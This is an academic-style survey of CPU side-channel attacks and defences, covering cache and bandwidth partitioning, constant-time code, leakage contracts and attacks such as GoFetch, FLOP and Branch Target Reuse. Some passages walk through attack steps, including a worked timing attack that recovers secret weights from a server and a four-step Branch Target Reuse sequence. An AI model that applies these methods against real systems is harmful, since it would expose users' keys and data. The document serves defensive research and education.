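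This is why the contract that Ge and colleagues proposed doesn't let the hardware adjust partitions by itself. They wrote that such a partition is no different from an ordinary shared cache in terms of information flow. Giving the operating system control isn't enough either if it adjusts partitions based on demand that depends on secrets. Shafiee and colleagues would let the operating system change the shares when a program enters a new phase, provided that the change reveals nothing sensitive.

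Schemes that guarantee each program a minimum level of service have the same weakness. They prevent one program from starving another, but they usually let a program exceed its share when the others are idle, so it can infer from its extra speed that they are idle.

The conflict is less severe when only one domain's information must be hidden from the other. Wassel and colleagues describe an earlier network design that gives priority to packets from the less secret domain. The more secret domain can use the leftover capacity, because information about the other's traffic is allowed to reach it. In the example, A could use B's idle slots if B's activity did not need to be hidden from A, as long as A's requests never delayed B's.

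Another way to share bandwidth is to disguise a program's traffic before it competes with other traffic. DAGguise, a design by Deutsch and colleagues, places a shaper between the protected program and the memory controller. The shaper follows a pattern fixed in advance, sending each request a set time after certain earlier ones have completed. It delays real requests that come too early and sends fake ones when the program has none ready. A spy who reconstructs the whole pattern learns nothing about the secret, because the pattern doesn't depend on it. When another program needs more bandwidth, the shaped requests take longer to complete, which delays later ones and leaves capacity for the other program.

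The pattern has to fix the order of the requests as well as their statistics. An earlier design, Camouflage, made the gaps between requests follow a chosen distribution, such as one gap of 200 cycles and one of 400. The program's behaviour could still determine which gap came first, and so reveal one bit of information to an attacker with a precise clock.

In simulations, DAGguise slowed a two-core system by 10%. The system performed 6% better than with Fixed Service on two cores and 12% better on eight. Deutsch and colleagues formally verified that a spy can't distinguish the shaped patterns, although the design doesn't hide when the program finishes. The result doesn't contradict the argument about schedulers, because the protected program's true demand still doesn't affect other programs, and the system still uses bandwidth for fake requests.

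### Power and clock frequency

The cores of a chip also share a limited supply of power and a limited ability to shed heat, and many processors lower their clock frequency when they approach those limits. A program can therefore slow down because of what another core is doing. It can also slow down because of its own data, since some values take more power to process. The Hertzbleed attack, disclosed in 2022, exploited this on Intel and AMD processors. Constant-time code took the same number of cycles for every secret, but the length of a cycle changed, and the researchers recovered keys from a server by timing its responses remotely. The remedy is to fix the frequency at a level the chip can sustain under the heaviest load. If a chip can always run at 3 gigahertz and usually manages 4, it loses a quarter of its usual speed when fixed at 3.

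### Taking away the clock

All these measures leave the attacker free to measure time. Browsers have instead tried making their clocks coarser and adding random variation. This takes far fewer resources than dividing hardware, but the differences in speed remain. Attackers can repeat an operation until the difference is large enough for a coarse clock to detect, or build their own clock from a second thread that counts continuously.

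Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *PhotoFinish*, showed that an attacker doesn't need a clock. Their method runs the target operation alongside a reference operation and observes which finishes later. This reveals whether the target operation was fast or slow, which is all that many cache attacks require. They tested the method on 38 processors with four different instruction sets, and its more sensitive form distinguished data in the fastest cache from data in main memory on every one. A version running inside a browser did the same on all the machines they tried. Yu (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Mitigating Micro-Architectural Side-Channel Attacks*, had already found ways to monitor a cache without a timer, but that work concerned one Apple processor, whereas Hornetz and colleagues' method works across designs.

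Removing the clock alone is therefore not a reliable defence. Hornetz and colleagues discuss also preventing a program's threads from writing to the same memory or from running truly in parallel. Either restriction would block the method as they describe it, but would also slow down programs that rely on these features for speed. Neither would stop an observer on another machine, who has their own clock. Partitioning works regardless of what the observer can measure, because it removes the difference they would be looking for.

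### What buyers and vendors pay for

Vendors and customers have accepted some separation, mostly where it sacrifices little. OpenBSD turned off hyperthreading on Intel processors by default in 2018, and since 2021 Linux has been able to reserve a core's threads for programs trusted to share it. Amazon and other cloud companies rent whole machines to customers who don't want to share, and those customers pay for the entire machine whether or not it is busy. Wassel and colleagues mention the Tile64, a processor with one network for users' programs and a physically separate one for the operating system and devices.

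Intel's server chips let the operating system assign parts of the shared cache to groups of programs and limit how quickly a core sends requests to memory. The request limit helps stop one program from crowding out another, but it doesn't give each program fixed time slots, so programs still queue for the same memory controller and can delay each other.

Yu accepts that running a program on dedicated hardware is a comprehensive defence, since most of these attacks need the attacker and the victim on the same machine. But he argues that it leaves too much hardware unused to be practical for general applications. Vougioukas (2019), in *Hardware Side-Channels*, a post for the chip designer Arm, reported that flushing the branch predictor at every context switch could reduce performance by as much as 40%. His own design keeps a little predictor state for each program, flushes the rest, and recovers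 up to a quarter of the loss. Overheads were far lower in the time protection tests, which used turns of 10 milliseconds, so the slowdown probably depends heavily on how often the system flushes.

These are arguments about cost. Two programs can't both have all of a finite bandwidth at once, so if they share it and the system wastes none, each can detect the other. But physics doesn't require them to share it. A cloud company that lost 27% of its throughput to Fixed Service would need about 37% more machines for the same work (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37). With a 10% loss, it would need 11% more. It could also protect only some of its memory, as Shafiee and colleagues suggest, and sell the rest to customers who prefer speed. Contention channels persist on cloud servers because few buyers have been willing to pay that much to remove them.

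The cost of separation also has a ceiling, which is the price of a separate machine. Designers may add any number of shared components that each need their own schedule, but a customer with a separate machine avoids contention in all of them. The price of that machine doesn't depend on how many channels researchers discover. However, each domain needs its own machine, so the total price rises with the number of domains, and the ceiling is of little use to a browser. Someone with pages from 20 websites open can't give each its own computer, so those pages will share a memory controller, and the browser's makers have to decide how much speed to give up for isolation.

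## Leaks that isolation does not address

A program that answers an attacker's requests can leak a secret through its response times, even if it runs on a separate machine and the system carefully divides and flushes its hardware. Isolation between domains also fails when a program runs an attacker's code inside its own memory, as browsers have done, and is harder when two domains have to exchange data.

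### A server with a zero-skipping multiplier

Suppose a company's server scores customers' data with 64 secret weights, each 0 or 1. A customer uploads 64 columns of 1,000 numbers. The server multiplies each number by its column's weight, adds up the results, keeps the score, and reports to the customer only that it has finished. The server runs alone on its machine. The machine's multiplier takes one cycle if either operand is 0 and three otherwise, so its leakage descriptor has two outcomes.

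An attacker poses as a customer and uploads 1,000 rows with 5s in one column and zeros in the other 63. The 63,000 multiplications by zero take one cycle each. The 1,000 multiplications in the column of 5s take one cycle each if that column's weight is 0 and three if it is 1. The total is 64,000 or 66,000 cycles, which is 32 or 33 microseconds at 2 gigahertz. The attacker learns all 64 weights by moving the 5s from column to column.

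Random network delays hide a difference of 1 microsecond in any single reply, but not in the average of many replies. If the delays are independent and have a standard deviation of 50 microseconds, the average of 250,000 replies has a standard deviation of 0.1 microseconds. The whole attack then takes 16 million requests, or about four and a half hours at 1,000 per second. The server could refuse so many requests. Pornin (2025) points out in *Constant-Time Code* that most side-channel attacks need repeated measurements, and recommends keys that a server uses only once. But a server can't replace every secret after one use, and the weights in this example have to stay the same.

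Some real multipliers take similar shortcuts. Pornin reports that the Arm Cortex-A53 and A55 finish a 64-bit multiplication early if one operand fits in 32 bits.

Partitioning and flushing can't stop the attack because it uses no shared or stored state. The induction over switches is still valid, but it shows only that the secret doesn't affect how long the observer's own instructions take. It doesn't cover when a message from the victim arrives.

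Padding closes this leak. In the worst case, every multiplication takes three cycles and the work takes 192,000 cycles, or 96 microseconds, so the server can hold each reply until 96 microseconds after it starts work. If a customer's data contains no zeros and half the weights equal 1, the work takes only 64 microseconds, but the reply arrives no sooner than it would with an ordinary three-cycle multiplier. The server could use the waiting time for other customers' requests, but the number of requests it can handle would then depend on the weights, and an attacker who keeps the server busy could measure that number.

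### Running an attacker's code inside the victim

Browsers run scripts from untrusted websites, and Linux can run users' eBPF programs inside the kernel. If this code shares an address space (the memory a program can reach directly) with the program running it, the sandbox relies on checks that a compiler adds to the code. Spectre bypasses these checks because the processor can act on a wrong prediction. As with TONTOU, flushing at domain switches doesn't help because no switch takes place.

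In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, described their attempts to repair the checks in software. For example, a compiler can use arithmetic to force every array position into the permitted range, even after the processor mispredicts a branch. But processors make several kinds of prediction, and each needs its own remedy. The researchers found no workable remedy for predictions about whether a read depends on an earlier write. They concluded that untrusted code could read all the memory in its address space on the hardware of the time, and they knew of no comprehensive software defence. A programming language therefore could not keep data confidential from code in the same address space, even if no correct execution would read that data.

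Browser makers responded by putting different websites in separate processes. Chrome has done this on desktop computers since 2018, and Firefox began to do so in 2021. Each process has its own address space, so the processor's wrong predictions while running a script can reach much less data. Linux's default settings now prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. These changes turn a leak inside one program into a leak between domains, which partitioning and flushing can address. Pages from the same site usually still share a process, so some exposure remains.

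The argument by McIlroy and colleagues is strong for the hardware they studied. It shows that software can't repair a sandbox when the processor's design guarantees nothing about transient execution, but it doesn't show that the problem is permanent.

### Domains that have to exchange data

When designers split a program into separate domains, the parts still need to communicate. Suppose domain S may send data to domain T, but T must not send anything back. The simplest method is a memory buffer that both can read. But T's reads change which lines are in the second-level cache, and S can detect the change by timing its own reads, so T can send messages to S without writing anything.

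According to Sison's slides, Varun Sethu tested possible remedies on seL4 in a 2025 undergraduate thesis. In one, the kernel copies the data from S's memory to T's when it switches between them. The two domains then share no cache lines, and in Sethu's tests S's timings no longer depended on how much T had read. The overhead was about 19 to 34% per page, roughly matching the worst-case duration of the copy.

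The alternative is to keep the shared buffer but reserve cache colours for it. This wastes cache space, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colours, and the kernel still has to reset that part of the cache at each switch. Sethu tried to reset it by prefetching the buffer, so that the same lines would be in the cache whatever T had done. The channel remained when the buffer had more lines than a cache set can hold. The cache evicts lines seemingly at random, so loading one line of the buffer can push out another. Sison adds that verifying this method would be infeasible without knowing the cache's eviction policy.

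Time protection therefore allows one-way communication on existing hardware, but the method that works is slow. Sison's group is now using an experimental RISC-V system whose last-level cache can flush a single partition on command. The group is adding the padding this flush needs.

### Constant-time code and its compilers

None of these measures helps the scoring server, whose attacker never runs code on the machine. The server's programmers could instead try to write constant-time code. Pornin explains that the name is slightly misleading, because the running time may vary as long as nobody can infer anything about a secret from it, even statistically.

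A program can raise a number *g* to a secret power by processing the exponent one bit at a time. Each step replaces the running result *r* with *r*² if the bit is 0 and with *gr*² if it is 1. A constant-time version computes both values and turns the bit into a mask of all 1s or all 0s, which selects one value without a branch, much as in the X25519 swap.

A compiler may undo this work. Pornin gives the example of a selection function derived from BearSSL, a cryptographic library from about 2015, compiled with a 2024 version of the Clang compiler. Clang detected that the masks represented a yes-or-no choice and replaced them with a test and a branch that copies data in one case and does nothing in the other, so the secret bit again affects both timing and memory accesses. The compiler is working as intended, since its purpose is to find faster programs with the same results. An empty piece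 of assembly code in the right place prevents the change, because Clang does not analyse what such code does. Pornin calls the trick fragile because some other compilers do.

Programmers can avoid the compiler by writing machine instructions directly. Pornin expects even this to fail in the long run, because some processors contain their own compilers. Nvidia's Denver chips translated frequently used code into an undocumented internal form and optimized it with data from earlier runs. Such a compiler could treat a repeatedly used key as a constant and produce code whose speed depends on it. Programmers can't inspect the translated code. Processors without such compilers also increasingly examine the values they process. Pornin notes that Apple's M3, M4 and A17 Pro chips use value prediction, one of the seven classes of optimization that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had warned about.

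Analysis tools can't settle the matter either. Pornin counts 55 tools that check or enforce constant-time behaviour, and all of them rely on assumptions about which instructions are safe. For example, he notes that the method by Flanders and colleagues works around multipliers that skip 0 and 1, but not one that finishes early for short operands.

Pornin's evidence about compilers is direct, since anyone can compile the function and look at the result. His argument about processors is partly a forecast. Transmeta, which sold chips with internal compilers in the early 2000s, was not commercially successful, and he doesn't claim that most current processors work this way. He also accepts that constant-time code is achievable on known hardware, for example by writing assembly for a simple Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. He concludes that portable source code can't guarantee constant-time behaviour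 on every compiler and chip, so programmers need a promise from the manufacturer to get that guarantee.

### Processor modes with data-independent timing

Intel and Arm have made limited promises of this kind. Intel calls its mode DOIT, for data operand independent timing. According to Pornin, the instructions it covers include integer arithmetic, multiplication and conditional moves, but not integer division or floating-point arithmetic. Only the kernel can turn the mode on. Arm's version, DIT, appeared in the Armv8.4-A architecture, and ordinary programs can control it. Apple's M-series chips support it, but most other Arm processors did not as of early 2025.

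On the scoring server, such a mode would make every multiplication take the same three cycles. This resembles padding, but the server's programmers don't have to know the worst-case duration of the whole program, and they can leave the mode off while the server does other work. The manufacturer can also keep the zero-skipping multiplier for data that isn't secret. In early 2025, the instructions on Intel's list took constant time in practice even with the mode off, but turning it on disabled other optimizations, such as prefetching based on the contents of memory.

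Both modes are off by default and, as Pornin notes, likely to slow programs down. They also cover only part of what a program does. Confidential text deserves the same care as an encryption key, so a server that handles it would still have to avoid branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets in all its processing. That is a much larger task than rewriting a cryptographic library.

### What a leakage contract permits

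A leakage contract generalizes these promises. Instead of listing safe instructions, it specifies what each instruction may reveal, which can be a single fact about an operand. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, give a formal definition. Let σ be a starting state, which consists of a program and the initial contents of the registers and memory. *C*(σ) is the contract trace, the sequence of facts that the contract lets the processor reveal when it runs the program from σ. *A*(σ) is what the attacker observes, such as the cycle in which each instruction finishes. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every pair of starting states σ and σ′,

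if *C*(σ) = *C*(σ′), then *A*(σ) = *A*(σ′).

The attacker can distinguish two runs only if their contract traces differ. If a program's secrets never affect its contract trace, the program leaks nothing to this attacker on any processor that satisfies the contract.

Suppose the contract for the zero-skipping chip allows a multiplication to reveal whether an operand is 0, and nothing else about data. A program has to multiply a secret byte *s*, between 0 and 255, by 7. Multiplying directly would reveal whether *s* is 0. The program can use three instructions instead:

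1. *t* = *s* + 1
2. *u* = 7 × *t*
3. *v* = *u* − 7

The result is 7(*s* + 1) − 7 = 7*s*, as required, and *t* is never 0, so the contract trace is the same for every secret. The table shows the time on this chip and on a later one whose multiplier also skips 1, assuming additions and subtractions take one cycle.

| Secret *s* | Multiplication | Contract trace | Cycles on this chip | Cycles on the later chip |
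|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 1 | no operand is 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 × 6 | no operand is 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 × 10 | no operand is 0 | 5 | 5 |

The program is safe on the first chip. The later chip violates the contract because the secrets 0 and 5 produce the same trace but different timings.

The same trick fixes the scoring server. If the server multiplies each number by the weight plus 1 and then subtracts the number, it never multiplies by a weight of 0. Multiplication is still faster when a customer's own number is 0, but the customer already knows which numbers those are.

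A contract can also be too strict or too loose. The first chip violates a contract under which multiplications must reveal nothing, because it computes 7 × 0 faster than 7 × 5. It satisfies a contract that allows them to reveal their operands in full, but that contract would rule out the three-instruction program, which is safe. A useful contract is sound, meaning it covers every leak, and precise, meaning it covers little else.

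### Contracts from open designs

Wang and colleagues built a tool called LeaSyn that derives contracts from a processor's circuit design. The user supplies a list of possible entries, such as "a division reveals whether its divisor is 0". LeaSyn then works as follows:

1. It simulates many pairs of runs and records which pairs an attacker can distinguish.
2. It chooses the set of entries that accounts for all of these pairs and for as few of the others as possible.
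3. It searches all runs up to a certain length for a leak that the draft contract misses. If it finds one, it adds that pair to the tests and returns to step 2.
4. It tries to prove that the contract holds for runs of any length.

In an example from the LeaSyn paper, a divider takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. The initial tests happen to include neither value, so the first draft contains nothing about divisors. The search then finds that dividing by 0 is faster than dividing by 5. If the user's list allows entries for particular values, LeaSyn adds one for 0, then finds that the divisor 1 also leaks and adds an entry for it. If the list offers only whole operands, LeaSyn has to allow the entire divisor to leak.

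LeaSyn found a contract for each of six versions of small open-source RISC-V cores and proved it sound, taking less than 48 hours per version. It started with about 128,000 test pairs for each version, and the attacker could see when each instruction finished. Precision in the table is the share of pairs distinguished by the contract that the attacker could also distinguish.

| Core | What the contract lets it reveal | Drafts that missed a leak | Precision |
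|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV (two versions) and Sodor | Control flow only | 0 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Ibex | Also zero divisors, the use and alignment of memory, and certain multiplications | 3 | 0.999 |
| Ibex with variable-time multiplier | Also the approximate size of one operand in a multiplication | 1 | 0.999 |
| Ibex with small cache | As for plain Ibex, plus the addresses of memory reads | 23 | 0.579 |

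Precision is low in the last row because LeaSyn's list of entries had none for what this cache leaks. The cache holds a single line, so it reveals only whether a program uses the same address twice in a row. LeaSyn therefore fell back on revealing whole addresses.

The number of failed drafts shows how much testing can miss. Even on Ibex, a simple core with a two-stage pipeline, 128,000 test pairs missed leaks that the systematic search found.

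These proofs apply to circuit designs, but only simple ones. LeaSyn doesn't cover transient execution or leaks that arise from a sequence of instructions, and the final proof relied on facts about each core that researchers had written by hand. The definition also assumes that every run starts with the same hidden state. An attacker who can prepare the caches or predictors beforehand breaks that assumption, unless the system first resets the processor to that state. Time protection therefore complements leakage contracts by fixing the state in which a program starts, while the contracts limit what the program reveals from there.

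### Contracts from closed chips

For most commercial processors, nobody outside the company can run such a proof. Moreno Sánchez and colleagues instead derive contracts by testing finished chips. Their tool, MALCOS, runs random programs with different inputs and looks for two runs that have the same contract trace but different measurements. From each such pair, it writes a new rule that says what an instruction reveals and under what condition. Pairs that the attacker can't distinguish keep the rule from being too broad. The user doesn't have to supply a list of possible leaks, so MALCOS can find unexpected conditions, such as a shortcut for both 0 and 1.

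To check the method, the researchers first tested it on five simulated targets with known leaks, including a multiplier that reveals whether an operand is 0 or 1. It found every leak. Precision was perfect except on one target, where the Intel version of the tool scored 0.79 because it exposed more address bits than necessary. The multiplier was simulated, so this test is not evidence that any commercial chip has such a multiplier.

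They then tested four Intel processors, from Skylake to Lunar Lake, with 260 million test runs on each, which took about 20 hours per processor. On all four, MALCOS found that timing or cache use revealed memory addresses, control flow, the repetition counts of string instructions, and divisions by zero. The results agreed with a public collection of measured instruction times. On two Arm processors, the Cortex-A72 and A76, they tested only 30 instructions that read or write memory, and the resulting contracts allow the chip to reveal which cache line a program used.

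Agreement across four Intel generations suggests that these basic leaks change slowly, but a leak's absence from such a contract is weak evidence that the processor doesn't have it. MALCOS covers only the leaks that its tests trigger. It can't represent leaks that involve several instructions, such as computation reuse, and it doesn't test code that runs in the kernel. A rule about one instruction at a time may also miss the effects of a prefetcher that reads memory contents. The definition that Moreno Sánchez and colleagues use is stronger than LeaSyn's in one respect, since it must hold for every starting hidden state, but even millions of tests can't prove that it holds.

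### Present chips and future ones

A contract that researchers derive from one chip may not hold for the next model, even if the proof behind it is complete. The three-instruction program was safe until the manufacturer added a shortcut for multiplying by 1, and no analysis of the earlier multiplier could have ruled out that change.

A contract that a manufacturer promises to keep does limit future optimizations. The manufacturer can add as many new predictors and shortcuts as it likes, provided the processor still satisfies the contract. They then expose nothing more to the attacker that the contract describes. A shortcut for 1 would have to stay off while the promise applies, or act only on data that isn't secret. New optimizations therefore don't have to bring new leaks of the kind the contract covers, although processing secret data loses some speed. The contract doesn't prevent leaks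 through anything it leaves out of the attacker's view, such as power use, or clock frequency if it counts only cycles.

A manufacturer's timing guarantee may not carry over unchanged to its later processors. Pornin reports that Intel guarantees data-independent timing automatically on processors older than the Ice Lake and Gracemont designs, but on those and later designs only if the kernel turns on a specific mode. An old cryptographic program may therefore run on a new Intel chip without the guarantee its developers relied on.

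## What the discoveries since 2018 show

Researchers have published new attacks on processors every year since January 2018, when Horn (2018) described Spectre and Meltdown on the blog of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. They may be working through a finite set of old flaws, or new processors may be adding flaws as fast as researchers find them.

One way to tell is to look at what was new about each discovery. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, a review of 83 papers on side-channel attacks, write that a new attack may exploit a component nobody had explored, improve a known technique, or carry a known attack over to a new processor design. Attacks that defeat an earlier repair are a fourth kind. A newly exploited optimization or a new design can add to the number of flaws. A new use of a known optimization usually means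 the flaw had been there all along, and a failed repair means a channel people believed closed was still open.

### Apple's processors and the 2021 forecast

In 2021, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues forecast that unusual optimizations from the research literature would appear in products. A weaker form of their most alarming example, a prefetcher that reads memory contents, was already in Apple's A14 and M1 processors, released in late 2020. Several of the same researchers reported this in *Augury* (2022).

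This prefetcher works on arrays of pointers, values that give the addresses of other data. When a program reads the data that each pointer in an array refers to, the prefetcher reads the next few pointers and fetches their data early. Like the two-level design described earlier, it may follow values just beyond the end of the array, but an attacker can't make it read memory at arbitrary addresses. The researchers found that it could reveal only values that were pointers, and they did not build a complete attack. Apple kept the prefetcher in its next two generations of processors.

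Chen, Wang and colleagues showed in *GoFetch* (2024) that the prefetcher was much more dangerous than previously thought, because it acts even when no program is stepping through an array. It examines data arriving in the cache, and if a value looks like a pointer, it fetches the data at that address.

The constant-time swap from the X25519 example shows how an attacker can use this. The swap exchanges two numbers if a secret bit is 1. The attacker supplies input that makes one of the numbers look like a pointer, and the program later reads the memory location that held the other number. If the secret bit was 1, the pointer-like number is now there, so the prefetcher follows it and leaves a trace in the cache, even though the program never uses the number as an address.

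On an M1, a program without special permissions extracted keys from four cryptographic implementations, including OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Extracting a 2,048-bit RSA key took less than an hour. Apple referred developers to its documentation on data-independent timing, a processor mode that disables the prefetcher on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Programs on those two chips have to disguise their intermediate values or run on the slower cores, where the prefetcher is inactive. Chen and colleagues also found a prefetcher of this type in Intel's Raptor Lake processors, but it acts in fewer situations and their attack did not work there.

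*SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom, January 2025) showed that if an instruction has read memory at regularly spaced addresses, Apple processors since the M2 and A15 predict the next address and start computing with the data there. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang, Genkin and Yarom, also January 2025) showed that if an instruction has returned the same value many times, Apple processors since the M3 and A17 Pro predict that it will do so again. A wrong prediction leads to transient execution, as in Spectre, but without a mispredicted branch.

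The researchers built web pages that exploited both predictors. The attack on the address predictor recovered email contents and browsing activity from Safari. The attack on the value predictor recovered location history and calendar entries from Safari and credit card details from Chrome. The researchers had told Apple about the two flaws in May and September 2024. Apple said publicly that it saw no immediate risk to users, and told the researchers that it planned to address the flaws in an update.

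*Adaptive Microarchitectural Optimizations to Improve Performance and Security of Multi-Core Architectures* (Ramhöj Holtryd, 2023) still listed value prediction among the optimizations that no manufacturer had yet put into a product, in the same year that Apple released the M3. FLOP was also worse than the 2021 analysis of value prediction had suggested. That analysis concentrated on what an observer learns from whether a prediction is right, but FLOP makes the processor act on a wrong prediction and so reach data the program should never read.

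The forecast therefore holds for at least two of the seven classes. Computation simplification exists in milder forms, such as multipliers that finish early for short operands, and Intel sold and then withdrew a limited version of silent stores. The Apple discoveries provide no evidence about computation reuse, pipeline compression or register-file compression. They also don't show whether Apple built its optimizations because Moore's law was slowing.

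### Branch Target Reuse

In 2026, VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published *Branch Target Reuse*, which describes an attack that exploits a predictor researchers had been attacking since 2018. The attack targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while the program runs and often reuse the same memory for new code. When that happens, the processor ensures that it runs the new instructions, but it may keep old predictions about where branches lead.

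The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gets the compiler to place a piece of code in memory and runs it, so that the predictor records its starting address.
2. The attacker gets the compiler to delete this code and put a second piece over part of the same memory.
3. The attacker triggers the same branch again. The predictor still supplies the old starting address, which now falls in the middle of the new code.
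4. The processor transiently runs the new code from that point, although no correct execution would start there.

If a processor starts reading in the middle of an instruction, it interprets the bytes as different instructions. In VUSec's attack on Linux, the second piece of code contains constants chosen by the attacker. When the processor starts reading at the wrong point, it treats these constants as instructions that read a secret and leave a trace in the cache.

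The Linux attack uses classic BPF, the predecessor of eBPF, so preventing ordinary users from loading eBPF programs doesn't stop it. According to Linuxiac, Linux still uses classic BPF to filter network traffic and system calls, and Docker and Chrome depend on it. Horn's 2018 demonstrations against the Linux kernel had already used eBPF, so this part of Linux has been useful to attackers for more than eight years.

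VUSec reports a leak rate of 8 bytes per second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 kilobytes per second on one Intel core design and 5.4 on another, about 700 times as much. TechRadar probably has the units wrong, since it also quotes someone calling the attack slow. At 8 bytes per second, the attacker can read about one 64-bit pointer each second, which is enough because the attacker doesn't have to copy all of memory. VUSec followed the kernel's list of running programs from one pointer to the next until it found the program that had loaded the root password's hash, then searched that program's memory.

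Linux has an optional defence that disguises constants in such code, but VUSec got around it by hiding instructions in jump distances. The attack took about three minutes on average on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and five on Lion Cove, according to a Russian trade report, Хакер's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026).

The evidence is weaker outside Linux on Intel. The researchers saw the underlying behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor they tested, but both complete attacks ran on Intel chips. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, old predictions survived when memory was reused, and VUSec estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second but did not complete one. In Oracle's GraalVM, a system for running programs in several languages, the researchers could make the processor jump past the instruction that keeps memory accesses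 inside the sandbox, but GraalVM's own activity erased the old predictions before the researchers could use them.

The manufacturers replied that processors already have a command to clear the predictor and that software should use it. Linux now clears the predictor on all cores when a classic BPF program reuses memory where other BPF code has run, and it avoids such reuse where it can. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that Oracle randomizes where GraalVM puts its code. Mozilla considered clearing the predictor but prioritized keeping websites in separate processes.

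As with TONTOU, the weakness was when software cleared the predictor, and flushing it only at domain switches would not stop the attack. A defense that relies on resets therefore has to specify which events require a reset as well as which state to erase.

Some other recent attacks also exploit familiar hardware. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) shows that errors in the processor's record of past branches can leak information across privilege boundaries, even with all Spectre mitigations enabled. *RISCy Cache Coherence* (2026) describes a cache attack that needs no timer. It relies on processors' separate instruction and data caches, which can hold different versions of the same memory. When a program overwrites one of its instructions and then runs it, the processor may run the old version if the instruction cache still holds it, so the program's result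 depends on what was in the cache. Coarser clocks can't hide this difference, but dividing or flushing the cache still removes the information behind it.

### Repairs that failed

After Spectre, Intel added a barrier meant to erase all predictions about where indirect branches, including returns, lead. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that the barrier left some return predictions in place on Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores, and he used them to build an attack on another process. He attributes the failure to faulty microcode. The barrier was one of the controls Intel introduced in 2018. Ge and colleagues found that year that Intel's revised controls closed every remaining channel they measured, but a test of one processor generation can't rule out a faulty reset in a later one.

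*Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) describes the seven-year-old flaw in Intel processors that Meierhans reported. The processors label each branch prediction as coming from an ordinary program or from the kernel, but they update the predictor slightly after the branch. If a program enters the kernel in that interval, the processor can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. The attack read kernel memory on six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6 kibibytes per second on Raptor Cove.

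This resembles the leak that Wistoff and colleagues found in CVA6, where a memory request issued before the flush left a trace after it. In both cases, the designers had protected the right component but had not waited for work already in progress. CVA6's full reset waits for that work to finish. Waiting might also have prevented Intel's flaw, though it would have added some delay whenever a program calls the kernel.

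Protections can also fail to isolate the right pieces of software from each other. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) summarizes VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich in which a customer's virtual machine manipulates branch predictions in the software that runs it on the host computer. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read that software's memory at 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys. The researchers found that clearing the predictor at selected moments would stop the attack with little slowdown in common situations.

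### Spectre on RISC-V processors

RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may use, and its first commercial chips were simple. In January 2018, the RISC-V Foundation, which then managed the standard, said that no announced RISC-V chip was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, also said its designs were unaffected. It explained that Meltdown did not affect its processors because they did not speculatively read memory that a program had no permission to access.

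These statements described the chips of the time. RISC-V does not forbid speculation, and later designers added it to make their chips faster. *Replicating and Mitigating Spectre Attacks on a Open Source RISC-V Microarchitecture* (Gonzalez, Korpan and colleagues, 2019) reproduced Spectre on BOOM, an open-source research core that runs instructions out of order.

*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tests all the out-of-order RISC-V processors on sale, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. All were vulnerable to several Spectre attacks, and the researchers were the first to read arbitrary kernel memory on one of these commercial chips. Compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V mostly lacked the protections common on Intel and Arm machines. RISC-V also has no instruction dedicated to stopping speculation, so the researchers had to experiment to find which existing instructions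 stop it. Linux developers have accepted several of their patches.

A new processor family can thus add flaws without any new optimization. Designers had known about Spectre for years and could have provided a barrier from the start, so the example doesn't suggest that such flaws are unavoidable. But avoiding speculation altogether wouldn't prevent all leaks. *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, the summary of a 2026 FOSDEM talk, reports powerful side channels even in simple RISC-V processors that run instructions in order.

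### How old the flaws were

The age of each flaw is better evidence about the supply of leakage channels than the number of attacks. The table compares the year the first affected processors went on sale with the year researchers published an attack or analysis.

| Flaw | On sale since | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's late labelling of predictions | 2018 | 2025 |
| Apple's memory-reading prefetcher | 2020 | 2022 |
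| Apple's address predictor | 2021 | 2025 |
| Intel's incomplete barrier | 2021 | 2024 |
| Apple's value predictor | 2023 | 2025 |

All five appeared in products in 2018, the year Spectre became public, or later, so researchers have not just been finding mistakes from before 2018. Apple's value predictor is an especially clear addition, because the M1 and M2 had none. However, these are well-known cases, not a random sample, and researchers tend to test new chips. The gaps of two to seven years between release and publication also show that flaws can be in use for years before anyone publishes them.

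### Four root causes

Ramhöj Holtryd argues that attacks on microarchitectural optimizations have four root causes: determinism, sharing, access violation and information flow. Roughly, determinism means that the hardware behaves predictably enough for an attacker to interpret the measurements. Sharing means that attacker and victim use the same hardware. An access violation lets a program reach, at least transiently, data it has no right to read, and information flow means that a secret affects something the attacker can observe. An attack may need only some of these.

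The framework brings together defences that otherwise look unrelated. Giving each domain its own part of a cache removes sharing, a data-independent timing mode removes one form of information flow, and a speculation barrier aims to prevent access violations. Ramhöj Holtryd's main conclusion is that eliminating any one of the causes an attack exploits, at any step, stops the attack. Removing sharing does not protect the scoring server with the zero-skipping multiplier, because the attack on it does not exploit sharing.

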